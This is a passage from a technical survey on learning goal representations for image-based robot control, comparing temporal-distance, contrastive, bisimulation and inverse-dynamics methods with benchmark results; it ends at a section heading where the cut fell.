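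### Results with and without images

The tests used OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recordings. On 13 tasks where the agent receives measurements instead of images, the dual representation averaged 41% success. Raw goals averaged 34%, and four earlier representations averaged between 9% and 35%, with VIP the lowest. The gain came mainly from robot-arm tasks. Success rose from 35% to 60% when the arm had two cubes to arrange. However, success fell from 47% to 31% in a task where a walking robot dribbles a football.

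The advantage also depended on how the policy learned. With one other learning method, the dual representation averaged 39% against 33% for raw goals. With another, it averaged 23% against 20%, and an earlier representation matched it. Since the goals in all these tasks are positions and joint angles, the gains can't come from ignoring lighting or backgrounds.

Seven further tasks used images of 64 × 64 pixels.

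| Image task | Raw goal image | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, medium maze | 66% | 78% |
| Walking robot, large maze | 26% | 40% |
| One cube | 53% | 58% |
| Two cubes | 9% | 9% |
| Drawer, window and cube | 25% | 26% |
| Button puzzle, 3 × 3 | 22% | 0% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 65% | 0% |

The dual representation did as well or better on five tasks, but the two puzzles bring its overall average down to 30%, compared with 38% for raw images. In these puzzles, pressing a button changes the colour of that button and its neighbours, and the robot has to reproduce the pattern in the goal image.

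Park and colleagues attribute the zeros to how the network combines the two images. With early fusion, the network stacks the current view and the goal image before processing them, so it can compare the same button in both from the first layer. With late fusion, it embeds each image separately and compares only the embeddings. A goal representation needs late fusion because it must process the goal alone. When they gave the raw-image policy late fusion too, it also scored zero on both puzzles, so temporal distance was not the cause.

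This matters for any latent distance, which also requires separate embeddings. Goal-Aware Prediction's joint embedding is an example of early fusion. In *DAGR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a repair that keeps the separate encoders but adjusts the goal embedding to the current state. It raised average success on the 13 tasks without images from 41% to 55%, mostly through better navigation, though success with two cubes fell from 60% to 35%. Success on both image puzzles stayed at zero. Lei and colleagues argue that the encoder had already blurred together the buttons' positions, so no later step could recover them.

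Late fusion doesn't always fail on such puzzles. In *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) encoded the two images separately with LeWorldModel's encoder, and the six methods they compared solved 25% to 40% of 3 × 3 puzzle trials. The two studies may have used goals at different distances, but late fusion evidently can work when the encoder keeps the button pattern.

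To test robustness, Park and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the evaluation goals in three environments. The dual representation was more robust to this noise than raw goals were. But Gaussian noise changes every number in the goal by a small, independent random amount, while a stray book in a photograph changes a whole patch and may look like part of the task. A more relevant test would add a book or change the lighting in the goal photo but not in the scene.

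### How accurate the distances need to be

In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) checked whether the distances themselves explain the benefit. They used simulated mazes without images, where they could calculate exact distances from the map. Replacing the learned representation with exact distances made no clear difference in six of nine comparisons, helped in two and hurt in one.

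They then gave each cell of a large maze a list of random numbers as its goal representation. A walking robot reached 32% of its goals with these random lists, 30% with exact distances and 32% with learned ones. When the same random lists described the robot's position instead of the goal, success was about 40 points higher. In these mazes, the goal representation apparently needed to do little more than identify the cell to reach.

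The result is less informative about photographs. A random code assigned to a cell is the same for every view of that cell, so lighting and clutter don't affect it. Identifying a place from a photograph requires ignoring those details, and the maze experiment did not test this.

Hyeon and colleagues found a larger effect in a system that breaks a long task into subgoals. They trained the embedding of each subgoal either to predict value, which reflects the time remaining, or together with the policy that had to act on it. On image tasks, training it with the policy rather than to predict value raised success from 5% to 53% with cubes and from 23% to 53% in the scene with a drawer and window. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, but the gaps are large.

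Their explanation is that an embedding can predict the time remaining without separating goals that are equally far away in different directions. In theory a complete list of distances separates them, as in the corridor, but a compressed approximation may not. The experiment raises a concern about dual representations but doesn't test them directly, because its value-based embedding also depended on the current state.

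### Learning from the data's own behaviour

Contrastive reinforcement learning avoids the chain of value estimates in steps 2 and 3. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train one encoder u for the current state and action and another, v, for the goal. The score is again an inner product:

f(s, a, g) = u(s, a)ᵀ v(g)

Training raises the score when g came later in the same recording and lowers it when g is a random state from the collection. With perfect training,

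exp f(s, a, g) = p(g | s, a) / p(g)

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of seeing g at a later moment after taking action a in state s, with sooner moments counting more, and p(g) is how common g is overall. The policy chooses the action with the highest score for its goal.

These probabilities describe the behaviour in the recordings, which may be far from the best behaviour. Suppose that in the corridor recordings, the robot turned back nine times out of ten when it reached position 3. The best policy gets from position 2 to position 4 in two steps, but the goal gets a low score because a step right from 2 led straight on to 4 only one time in ten. The policy may still choose correctly, because a step left would make reaching position 4 even less likely. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one round of training gives a policy at least about as good as the one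 that collected the data. Improving the policy again requires new recordings.

The method made progress on the two hardest image tasks, pushing a puck and moving an object between bins, where the earlier methods tested made none. Its success rate at pushing fell from 75% to about 35% when the camera moved with the robot's arm, partly because a wall then hid the puck at the start.

In Park and colleagues' comparison, a contrastive goal representation averaged 15% on the 13 tasks without images, while the dual representation averaged 41%. But the policy learner can matter more than the goal representation. In the large maze without images, contrastive reinforcement learning with raw goals reached 87%, while the dual representation with their main learner reached 28%.

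As in time-contrastive learning, negatives from other recordings can encourage the encoder to keep distractors. Many of the random states here come from other recordings, so the encoder may keep any lighting that stays constant within a recording.

### Correcting the cost of a frozen encoder

Someone who already has a working encoder and world model may want to change only the latent distance. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) does this with an adapter, a small network that transforms the embeddings of the predicted outcome and the goal image just before the planner compares them. The world model and the encoder, a general-purpose vision network called I-JEPA, stay unchanged.

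In their main test, a ball has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in another room. The original distance is often low just across the wall from the goal, where the ball looks close but has a long way to go. Near the goal the distance works well, so the planner first practises from nearby starting points and then from wider and wider areas. After a successful attempt, the adapter learns that later views should have a lower cost than earlier ones. For an earlier view e and a later view l, the loss is

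L = max(0, m + c(l) − c(e))

where c is the adapted squared distance to the goal and m is a margin. If m is 0.1 and the costs are 0.5 for the earlier view and 0.6 for the later one, the loss is 0.2. It falls to zero once the later view's cost is at least 0.1 below the earlier one's. Training also uses failed attempts, ranking views by how closely they resemble successful routes.

With goals the adapter had not seen in training, successes rose from 27 to 49 out of 50 trials (54% to 98%). Most of the gain came from the 23 trials where the wall blocked the direct path, in which successes rose from 4 to 22. In a U-shaped maze, overall success rose from 82% to 96%.

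Mylonas and Spyropoulos then moved the wall and doorway to new places without retraining the adapter. Over 16 combinations of layout and goal, they checked whether, of two positions, the one with the shorter legal route to the goal was also scored as closer. The original distance ordered 71.9% of pairs correctly, and the adapted distance ordered 85.8% correctly. For positions across the wall from the goal, accuracy rose from 48.5%, no better than guessing, to 77.1%. This test compared rendered views and did not run the planner in the new layouts.

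Yuan and colleagues also kept an encoder fixed, LeWorldModel's, but learned a distance that can differ by direction:

d(s, g) = α · (‖S(s) − S(g)‖ + maxⱼ max(0, Aⱼ(g) − Aⱼ(s)))

S and A are learned functions of the embeddings, and α sets the scale. The first part is the same in both directions, while the second adds distance in only one. If one entry of A tracked a mug's height, lifting the mug from the floor to the table would add distance, but knocking it off the table would not. A policy trained with this distance matched LeWorldModel's planner on Push-T and beat it by 15 to 30 percentage points on three other tasks. Results were mixed on six other image tasks. The policy solved 40% of the 3 × 3 puzzles, compared with 25% for the planner, but reached 11% of goals in a simple maze, where a policy that copied recorded actions reached 29%.

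Both methods correct for obstacles and detours, but neither set of experiments added distractors. The adapter might also learn to discount a flickering lamp, which doesn't help to order views by progress, but only if the lamp flickers during practice. The doorway task took 6,121 practice attempts, each with a signal for success or failure, though its state consists of just two coordinates. Mylonas and Spyropoulos expect the required number of starting positions to grow rapidly in tasks with more dimensions, such as moving several objects on a table.

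## With recorded behaviour: grouping states by their consequences

Recordings sometimes include rewards as well as actions, and a learner can then group views by what follows from them. Bisimulation treats two states as equivalent when they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent next states, however different they look. Unlike an analysis of the dynamics alone, it can ignore a book that the robot can move, if the reward doesn't depend on the book and the book doesn't obstruct the mug.

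In the strict definition, the rewards have to match for every possible action, and so do the chances of moving into each group of equivalent states. Estimated rewards and probabilities rarely match exactly, so most methods use a distance instead. It is zero for equivalent states and grows as their consequences diverge. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, analyse a widely used version that considers only the actions of one policy:

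d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ · W(P₁, P₂)

r₁ and r₂ are the expected rewards in the two states, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of their next states, and γ is the discount, as before. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average d between the two sets of possible next states when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. If each state has only one possible next state, W is the distance d between those two next states. d is defined in terms of itself, but we can compute it by setting every distance to zero and reapplying the definition until the distances settle.

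### Two tables that differ only in the lamp

Suppose a mug is either where it belongs or one or two places away. A lamp is on or off and stays that way. The policy moves the mug one place closer per step until it is in place, then leaves it there. The reward is 1 for every step that starts with the mug in place and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9.

| States compared | Reward difference | Distance between next states | d |
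|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in place, lamp on or off | 0 | The same pair again | d = 0.9d, so 0 |
| Mug one place away, lamp on or off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mug one place away, or in place | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mug two places away, or one | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mug two places away, or in place | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

Switching the lamp adds nothing to the distance, even if it changes every pixel. The distances between mug positions match the differences in long-run value. That value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 with the mug in place, 9 with it one place away, and 8.1 with it two places away. In general, the distance between two states is never smaller than the difference in their values under the policy.

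As with temporal distance, these results depend on what counts as success, because bisimulation can ignore the lamp only if the reward doesn't depend on it. If the whole photograph has to match, the state with the mug in place gets a reward of 1 forever with the lamp on and 0 forever with it off. The distance between those two states then satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, so d = 10, the largest possible for rewards between 0 and 1.

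To train an encoder, a program draws random pairs of recorded steps. For each pair, it computes the right-hand side of the formula using the current embeddings of the next states, then adjusts the encoder so that the latent distance between the two starting states is closer to that value. Deep Bisimulation for Control, the method that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tried to fix, works this way.

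### Comparing tasks instead of states

An agent that receives a new goal photograph each time has no single reward function. The drawer matters when the photograph shows a closed drawer, and the button matters when it shows a pressed button. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply the metric to pairs. They call a state together with a goal a task, and two tasks are close if the policy earns similar rewards while carrying them out:

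d(s₁, g₁; s₂, g₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ · W(next states of task 1, next states of task 2)

The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Closing a red drawer on a tidy table can then count as similar to closing a blue drawer on a cluttered one.

An encoder φ(s, g) that takes a state and a goal together generalizes poorly to combinations that weren't in its training data. Goal-conditioned bisimulation therefore also trains an encoder e(s) for single images.

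1. The program draws two recorded steps, each with its own goal.
2. It adjusts φ so that the distance between φ(s₁, g₁) and φ(s₂, g₂) matches |r₁ − r₂| plus γ times the distance between the same tasks one step later.
3. It adjusts e so that e(g) − e(s) matches φ(s, g) − φ(g, g).
4. It trains the policy on the same steps. The policy receives e(s), together with either e(g) or φ(s, g).

The term φ(g, g) represents a task already finished. It should be the same for every goal, so it provides a common zero point. Leaving it out noticeably reduced success.

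The subtraction in step 3 lets an example of one task specify the goal of an analogous one. Suppose two photographs from another room, s_a and g_a, show a button before and after someone presses it. Adding φ(s_a, g_a) to e(s) gives roughly the embedding of the robot's own scene with the button pressed, so nobody needs a photograph of that result.

In principle, such a pair of photographs can also show more of what a person wants than a single goal image can. If a mug moves from 25 cm to 40 cm between the photographs while the book and the lamp stay put, the difference contains only the mug's movement. It is still unclear whether the person wants the mug at 40 cm or wants it moved 15 cm along.

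The bound on values carries over to tasks:

|V(s₁, g₁) − V(s₂, g₂)| ≤ d(s₁, g₁; s₂, g₂)

If a policy has a value of 0.8 on one task, its value on a second task 0.1 away is at least 0.7. This bound holds for the exact metric, which a trained encoder only approximates.

Two tasks can be a small distance apart and still need different actions. If the policy takes ten steps to open a drawer and ten steps to press a button, it earns the same rewards in the same order, so the formula puts the two tasks at distance zero. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the number of steps in a task partly determines which other tasks count as similar.

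They also prove that if any state can be a goal, the two encoders together keep enough information for every reward that depends only on the state. The drawback is that the single-image encoder e has to record the book, because some goal will involve it. Only φ can drop the book when the goal doesn't involve it.

### Drawers, buttons and video backgrounds

The team tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to move a drawer to the position shown in a goal image. In a harder version, the goal could instead be to press a button. Each scene had a drawer of random colour and position and up to four irrelevant objects. Some tests also added real video in the background. The agents learned from 50,000 recorded steps from a scripted controller with added noise, which reached its goal about 80% of the time.

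| Success rate | Goal-conditioned bisimulation | Pair encoder only | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 53.3% | 26.9% | 46.3% |
| Drawer, with video | 44.8% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Button and drawer | 44.0% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| Button and drawer, with video | 32.2% | 25.5% | 11.5% |
| Button and drawer, goal from another scene | 40.3% | – | 28.0% |
| Button and drawer, goal from another scene, with video | 30.3% | – | 11.2% |

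The main benefit of goal-conditioned bisimulation was robustness to video. On the drawer task, adding video reduced its success rate by about a sixth and the autoencoder's by more than two fifths. Without video, the autoencoder did better than bisimulation on the harder task.

For the ordinary tests, the scripted controller completed the task, the simulator saved the last frame as the goal image, and the robot then started in the same scene with the objects in the same places. These tests are easier because distractors that don't move look the same in both images. The tests with a goal image from another scene are harder. In the example photographs, the drawer was in a slightly different position, and its colour, the loose objects and the video could also differ. The success rate was 40.3%, compared with 44.0% on the same task with an ordinary goal image, and a gap that small could easily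 be due to chance.

The method relied on the rewards in the recordings, which someone with only a photograph would lack. The simulator gave a reward when the drawer handle or the button was in the right position, wherever the loose objects were, so the rewards already indicated that those objects were irrelevant.

### When every reward is zero

Rewards for reaching a goal image are zero until the robot succeeds, and an untrained robot may never succeed. Let D be the largest distance between any two states. If every reward is zero, the reward difference vanishes from the formula and only the discounted distance between next states remains. That distance can't exceed D, so with γ = 0.9

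D ≤ 0.9 · D

which is possible only if D = 0. The metric then treats a mug in place and a mug on the floor as the same state. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove the general version, in which D is at most the largest difference in expected reward divided by 1 − γ.

The strict definition is less prone to this problem because it covers every action, including those that would have earned a reward, whereas a metric based on one policy covers only the actions that policy takes. The problem can also reinforce itself, since a policy can't learn to reach a goal if its encoder gives every state the same embedding.

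Sparse rewards can also cause the opposite failure. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong narrowed the rewarded range of angles in a pole-balancing task to 1% of its usual size. The embeddings from Deep Bisimulation for Control grew without limit because nothing kept the predicted next states within the range of real ones. The agent failed the task, which a standard agent without bisimulation solved.

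To prevent runaway growth, they cap the length of the embeddings so that no distance can exceed the theoretical maximum. To prevent collapse, they add a bonus reward for steps that the world model predicts badly, and they train the encoder to help predict which action the agent took between two frames. They tested agents on a task where a car has to rock its way up a hill, with random numbers added to the state as distractors. Agents needed both the cap and the bonus to succeed, and action prediction made learning faster and steadier.

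*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the difference between two states' rewards with the difference between random draws from their predicted rewards. A network predicts a bell curve of rewards for each state, and each curve has a minimum width, so the distance can't shrink to zero. For example, if both curves have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average absolute difference between draws is 2 × 0.1/√π ≈ 0.11.

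But noise alone contains no information about which details are relevant. If the curves are equally wide everywhere and all rewards are zero, the formula puts every pair of states at the same distance, 0.11/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 1.1, including pairs that differ only in the lamp. That information has to come from real rewards. The predictor helps to spread it because it predicts the total reward over several future steps, so a state shortly before a success starts to look different from the rest. Liang and colleagues also use the metric to give the agent a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, and report better results than other exploration methods on simulated robot-arm and maze tasks.

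### Gaps in the recordings

Learning distances from fixed recordings can fail even when the recordings contain rewards. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two recorded steps, both with zero reward, that end in states from which no recording continues. An encoder can place the two starting states 0.9 apart and the two end states 1 apart. The training error is then zero, because 0.9 = 0 + 0.9 × 1 satisfies the formula exactly. The true distance between the starting states might still be zero, and the recordings contain nothing that would correct the mistake.

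Zang and colleagues penalise distances that are too small somewhat more than distances that are too large, which makes the encoder rely more on transitions in the data. Park and colleagues use the same technique to learn temporal distances. Zang and colleagues also multiply reward differences by 1 − γ when the latent distance has a fixed upper limit. Without this scaling, one existing bisimulation method failed on almost every non-image dataset. On eight image datasets of simulated bodies walking and running, the two changes together raised that method's total score from 3,507 to 4,043. The best method without bisimulation scored 3,571.

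The formula can also merge states that need different actions, because it compares average rewards. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two states with the same two actions. One action earns 1 and the other earns 0, but the rewarded action is different in each state. A policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability averages ½ in both states, so the distance is zero. The team instead compares the rewards for every pair of actions, one from each state, and averages the differences, which gives ½. But this also puts a state ½ away from an exact copy of itself, so a distance above zero no longer shows that anything relevant differs.

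### Leaving the reward out altogether

JEPA-Bisim, the method of Toso and colleagues, drops the reward term on purpose. DINO-WM learns without rewards, and a reward term would tie it to one task. The method keeps DINO-WM's vision network and adds a small encoder that reduces the 384 numbers for each image patch to 32. It trains this encoder together with the world model so that the distance between two embeddings matches the discounted distance between their predicted successors:

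‖w₁ − w₂‖ ≈ γ · ‖T(w₁, a₁) − T(w₂, a₂)‖

Here w is the new embedding and T is the world model's prediction after action a. The planner works as in DINO-WM but uses the new embeddings.

Similarity in how states evolve does not seem to be enough to decide which states belong together, although Toso and colleagues argue that it is. With no reward term, the formula's only bounded solution is zero everywhere, just as when every reward is zero. The encoder could satisfy the formula by giving every image the same embedding, so what it retains depends heavily on the separate rule that prevents collapse.

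That rule requires the embeddings in each training batch to spread out, usually in every direction, which would preserve information about the background along with everything else. Toso and colleagues found that in their maze task, the direction in which the pretrained embeddings vary most mainly reflects the background and layout. They therefore drop the requirement for that direction after a warm-up period and keep it for the others. Before this change, embeddings of the same maze position on different backgrounds were still clearly separate. Afterwards, the embeddings grouped better by position.

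The method's robustness therefore depends on an assumption about where the pretrained network stores the background. Toso and colleagues saw the same pattern in three such networks but note that it may not hold for every network or environment. If a large moving object caused most of the variation, the same rule could let the encoder discard the object.

### How well JEPA-Bisim plans

In PointMaze, a ball has to roll through a maze to a goal. The team changed the background in four ways and added moving dots in a fifth test. They also trained a version of DINO-WM on recordings, 40% of which had randomly changed backgrounds.

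| PointMaze | DINO-WM | DINO-WM, randomised backgrounds | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, normal background | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Average loss over the five changes | 21.5% | 7.8% | none (3.1% gain) |
| Loss with the strongest colour gradient | 40% | 22% | 0% |

The losses are relative to each model's own success on the normal background. With the strongest gradient, DINO-WM reached 48% of its goals, DINO-WM with randomised backgrounds reached 64%, and JEPA-Bisim reached 78%. The gap between JEPA-Bisim and plain DINO-WM is unlikely to be chance over 50 episodes, but the gap between JEPA-Bisim and the randomised version could be. The randomised backgrounds also didn't include a gradient that strong, so a wider range might have closed that second gap. Randomisation is the simpler option to try first for anyone who can alter the backgrounds of their recordings.

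On Push-T, the team trained both models on only 1,000 samples, compared with 18,500 in the full set. The five changes reduced DINO-WM's success rate by an average of 47.6% and JEPA-Bisim's by 7.8%. However, JEPA-Bisim had a lower success rate without the changes, at 36% compared with 48%. With them, DINO-WM averaged about 25% and JEPA-Bisim about 33%, so JEPA-Bisim's advantage is smaller than the relative losses suggest. Moving dots reduced DINO-WM's success rate by three quarters, whereas in the maze they had made it fail only one more episode.

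Toso and colleagues say that they changed the backgrounds at test time, but they don't specify whether the goal images had the new backgrounds too. Their diagram marks the start and the goal on the same background, which suggests that the two images matched. If so, the experiment shows that an unfamiliar background no longer disrupts the encoder or the world model, but not that JEPA-Bisim can compare a scene with a goal image that has a different background.

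The results also depend on the pretrained network. With an encoder trained from scratch, success on the normal background fell to 68% and the average loss rose to 29.4%, worse than DINO-WM's. With SimDINOv2, another pretrained network, the average loss was 3%, but success on the normal background was only 40%.

### A variational version

Freed and colleagues, whose method did so well on the Distracting Control Suite, return to using rewards but don't try to match distances. They train an embedding z to be a good enough summary of everything the agent has seen. For each step, the training score is

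log [p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / q(zₜ | full history)] + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ)

The first term compares two predictions of the next embedding. The world model p uses only the previous embedding and action, while a second network q uses the whole history of images and actions. Suppose the embedding no longer records which way the mug is sliding. Then q might give the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 and p only 0.2, so the first term is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4. It rises to zero when the embedding contains everything q can use. The second term increases as predictions of the reward become more accurate. The method is called variational because it adapts the framework behind variational autoencoders, with these two terms in place of image reconstruction.

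Freed and colleagues prove that if an embedding can meet both requirements exactly, the best-scoring encoder groups histories into a valid bisimulation. But an encoder that keeps all the information in a history also meets both requirements. To encourage the encoder to drop distractors, the method gives every embedding the same length and then adds a fixed amount of noise, which limits how much information the embedding can hold. The reward term is also essential, because if every image had the same embedding, neither network could predict better than the other, and only the rewards would separate states.

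This version averaged 701 on the suite, while an earlier bisimulation method called HRSSM averaged 599 and Deep Bisimulation for Control averaged 68. Removing the rival network lowered the average to 606, and replacing it with image reconstruction lowered the average to 417. The largest gain over HRSSM, from 598 to 930, came on a task where an arm has to reach a randomly placed target. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods under-represent the target because the arm can't move it, although the target determines the reward.

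The same task shows why this embedding might be a poor way to compare goal photographs. Its nearest neighbours matched the arm's position relative to the target, but sometimes with the whole arrangement rotated. Rotation doesn't affect the original reward, but if the goal is to match a photograph of the arm pointing left, the embedding may have discarded the arm's direction. Freed and colleagues note that the agent has to learn a new embedding whenever the reward changes.

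### Replaying the same actions in different rooms

In *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argue that learning a separate bisimulation for every possible goal image is inefficient. They look for one embedding that works for all goals and is the same for two images exactly when they show the same hidden state, a property they call perfect alignment. Their method needs several training environments that look different but behave the same way.

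1. The robot acts in one environment, and the program records its actions.
2. The robot repeats the same actions in the other environments. If the movements are nearly deterministic, every environment is in the same hidden state at each step, while the backgrounds, table surfaces and object colours differ.
3. Training pulls the embeddings of these matching frames together and pushes those of random frames from the same environment apart.
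4. A decoder reconstructs each image from its embedding and a label for the environment. The label supplies the background, so the embedding doesn't have to.
5. The robot practises with latent distance as its reward, as in RIG.

Only 15% of the data has to come from repeated actions. The team trained in three environments, each with a still background, and tested with new backgrounds, including moving video. The table gives the average final error, where lower is better. Han and colleagues built their method on Skew-Fit, a successor to RIG that practises on more varied goals.

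| Task | Perfect alignment | Skew-Fit | Deep Bisimulation for Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the hand to a point | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.185 |
| Opening a door | 0.106 | 0.194 | 0.320 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Picking up an object | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

Alignment closed between a half and two thirds of the gap to a Skew-Fit agent that dealt with only one environment. Bisimulation did worst on all four tasks, even though it received rewards based on the true distance to the goal. But this version was designed for a single reward function, and the experiments came before goal-conditioned bisimulation. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues got weak results from a pair encoder alone, which supports the objection. Their second encoder was meant to address it, though, and they didn't compare their method with perfect alignment.

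Bisimulation needs rewards that ignore the distractors. Alignment works without rewards, but someone has to build several versions of the scene and start each one in the same state. This is easy in a simulator but laborious on a real table, where small errors also add up until repeating the same actions no longer leads to matching states.

Han and colleagues changed only the look of the scenes, so the aligned embedding still has to record a book that the robot can move. A designer could try starting the book in a different place in each environment, out of the mug's way. Matching frames would then show the mug in the same position but the book in different ones, which would encourage the encoder to ignore the book.

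## With recorded actions: keeping only what the agent can affect

Inverse dynamics needs only camera frames and the actions taken between them, whereas bisimulation needs rewards and perfect alignment needs several copies of the same scene. A network receives the embeddings of two frames and predicts which action led from the first to the second. The encoder is trained to reduce the network's prediction errors.

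Suppose a robot can slide a mug 5 centimetres left or right. If the mug is at 25 centimetres in one frame and 30 in the next, the robot slid it right. An encoder that records the mug's position provides enough information to predict the action perfectly, so also recording the lamp or the video on the wall would not improve the prediction. This may explain why action prediction held up so well against moving backgrounds in the walker tests of Ortiz and colleagues.

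The encoder can leave such details out, but action prediction alone doesn't require it to. The raw photograph would allow a perfect prediction too, so a method also needs some way to penalize extra information.

### Why one step is not enough

Suppose a robot stands on a ring of six positions and can step forward, step back or stay. An encoder gives positions 1 and 4 code A, positions 2 and 5 code B, and positions 3 and 6 code C. Going from A to B always takes a step forward, whether the robot moved from 1 to 2 or from 4 to 5. Going from A to C always takes a step back. The three codes therefore predict every action without error, yet a goal photo taken at position 4 gets the same code as a view from position 1, on the opposite side of the ring.

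The example adapts one from Lamb and colleagues, whose method, AC-State, makes the network look further ahead. It predicts the first action on the way to a frame k steps later, where k is a random number from 1 to K:

L = −log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

Suppose the robot starts at position 2 and takes two actions. If it ends at 4, its first action was a step forward. If it ends at 1, it first stepped back or stayed. An encoder that gives the same output for camera frames from 1 and 4 can't distinguish these cases, so its loss is higher.

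Looking further ahead also helps with objects. Over one step, the gripper's movement usually reveals the robot's action, whatever happens to the mug. After several steps, the gripper may be back where it started, and only the mug's new position shows what the robot did first.

To keep out irrelevant details, AC-State limits the encoder to a fixed set of codes and trains it to use as few as possible. Distances between these codes are meaningless, so the program counts how often each action leads from one code to another, then searches the resulting map for the shortest route to the goal photo's code.

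Lamb and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that moved at random among nine positions for six hours, in front of a television, flashing lights and people walking by. A classifier identified the arm's position from AC-State's codes 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 86.8% with codes from one-step prediction, because that encoder had merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts. With codes from an autoencoder, its accuracy was only 20.8%.

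### When AC-State works, and a correction

The proof that AC-State recovers exactly the controllable state rests on several assumptions:

- The controllable part of the world has a finite number of states. This rules out continuous movement, and Lamb and colleagues consider tasks with several objects infeasible because the combinations multiply.
- The same action in the same controllable state always has the same result.
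- The robot can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps. Knocking a mug off the table breaks this assumption if the robot can't pick it up again.
- Distractors affect neither the controllable state nor the choice of actions.
- The recordings cover every action in every controllable state.

Even then, AC-State can fail, as Levine, Stone and Zhang proved in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024). In one of their examples, a robot at a junction can go left or right, and each direction takes it around a separate loop with two stops and back to the junction. Its actions have an effect only at the junction. To predict actions, the encoder only has to distinguish the junction, the left loop and the right loop. AC-State therefore gives both stops on the left loop the same code, so a goal photo of the first would match the second.

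The dynamics here are periodic, because the robot can return to a place only after a multiple of three steps. The robot can reach both left-hand stops from the junction, but never after the same number of steps, so looking further ahead can't separate them.

The proposed fix, ACDF, adds a second task of predicting the next code from the current code and the action. The first left-hand stop leads to the second, and the second leads to the junction. If the two stops shared a code, it couldn't predict both next codes, so the encoder has to separate them. Levine and colleagues also show that looking D steps ahead may not be enough even without periodicity, but that 2D² + D steps are. For D = 3 that bound is 21 steps, although their four-state example needs only 4.

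In a maze task with periodic dynamics, AC-State learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19 of 20. Both succeeded every time in the ordinary version. Levine and colleagues call the failures edge cases, since a single state where the robot can stay put is enough to prevent them. Most robot arms meet this condition because they can pause.

The fix can still fail on the ring if the robot has no "stay" action, because the robot then alternates between odd and even positions. If the recorded actions are random, AC-State merges positions 1 and 4 however many steps ahead it looks. ACDF merges them too, because codes A, B and C predict one another perfectly. The merge is correct by the theory's definitions, since the switch between odd and even happens whatever the robot does. But a goal photo taken at position 4 would then also match position 1, which is wrong for the person who took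 it.

### Sensorimotor World Models

More recent work uses inverse dynamics in world models such as LeWorldModel, which plan with continuous embeddings. To avoid collapse, where every image gets the same embedding, LeWorldModel follows a rule that spreads the embeddings out. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, replaced that rule with action prediction:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ‖âₜ − aₜ‖²

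The first term is the error in predicting the next embedding, and the second is the error in predicting the action. If half the actions are −1 and half are +1, a network with a collapsed encoder can do no better than guess 0, which gives an average squared error of 1. An encoder that records the movement can reduce this error to 0.

The first term also penalizes recording unpredictable distractors in the embedding. In one test, the actions moved one dot while another moved at random. Nearly all the variation in the 64-number embedding lay in two directions, which matches the two coordinates of the controlled dot. A looping video should be harder to remove, because the model can learn to predict it, and the penalty for recording it is then small.

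What the encoder keeps depends on the available actions. Ivashkov and colleagues showed this with a triangle that always moved and turned. They varied which of these changes the recorded actions controlled, then trained a decoder to redraw the triangle from each frozen embedding.

| Recorded actions control | What the decoder drew |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The same average picture every time |
| Position | A round blur in the right place |
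| Position and rotation | A sharp triangle pointing the right way |

The second encoder would produce almost the same output for goal photos of the triangle pointing left and pointing right. That is useful if the direction is irrelevant, but if it matters, the planner can't check it.

In planning tests, the method roughly matched a retrained LeWorldModel on three two-dimensional tasks. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for LeWorldModel. However, the weight λ had to be tuned separately for each task, from 0.1 to 30, and the value that suited one task made the model collapse on another.

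This approach is weaker on objects that the robot moves only indirectly. A linear readout explained 66% of the variation in the Push-T block's orientation, compared with 93% for LeWorldModel's rule. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, found a similar weakness in a version that picks the recorded action out of a list of alternatives. It succeeded in 86.7% of Push-T trials, compared with 93.2% for LeWorldModel. They attribute the gap to action prediction giving too little weight to objects the robot barely controls. But in a scene with a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube, their version succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 58% for LeWorldModel. Random actions succeeded in 52%, so many of those trials were easy.

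### CF-JEPA: planning with part of the embedding

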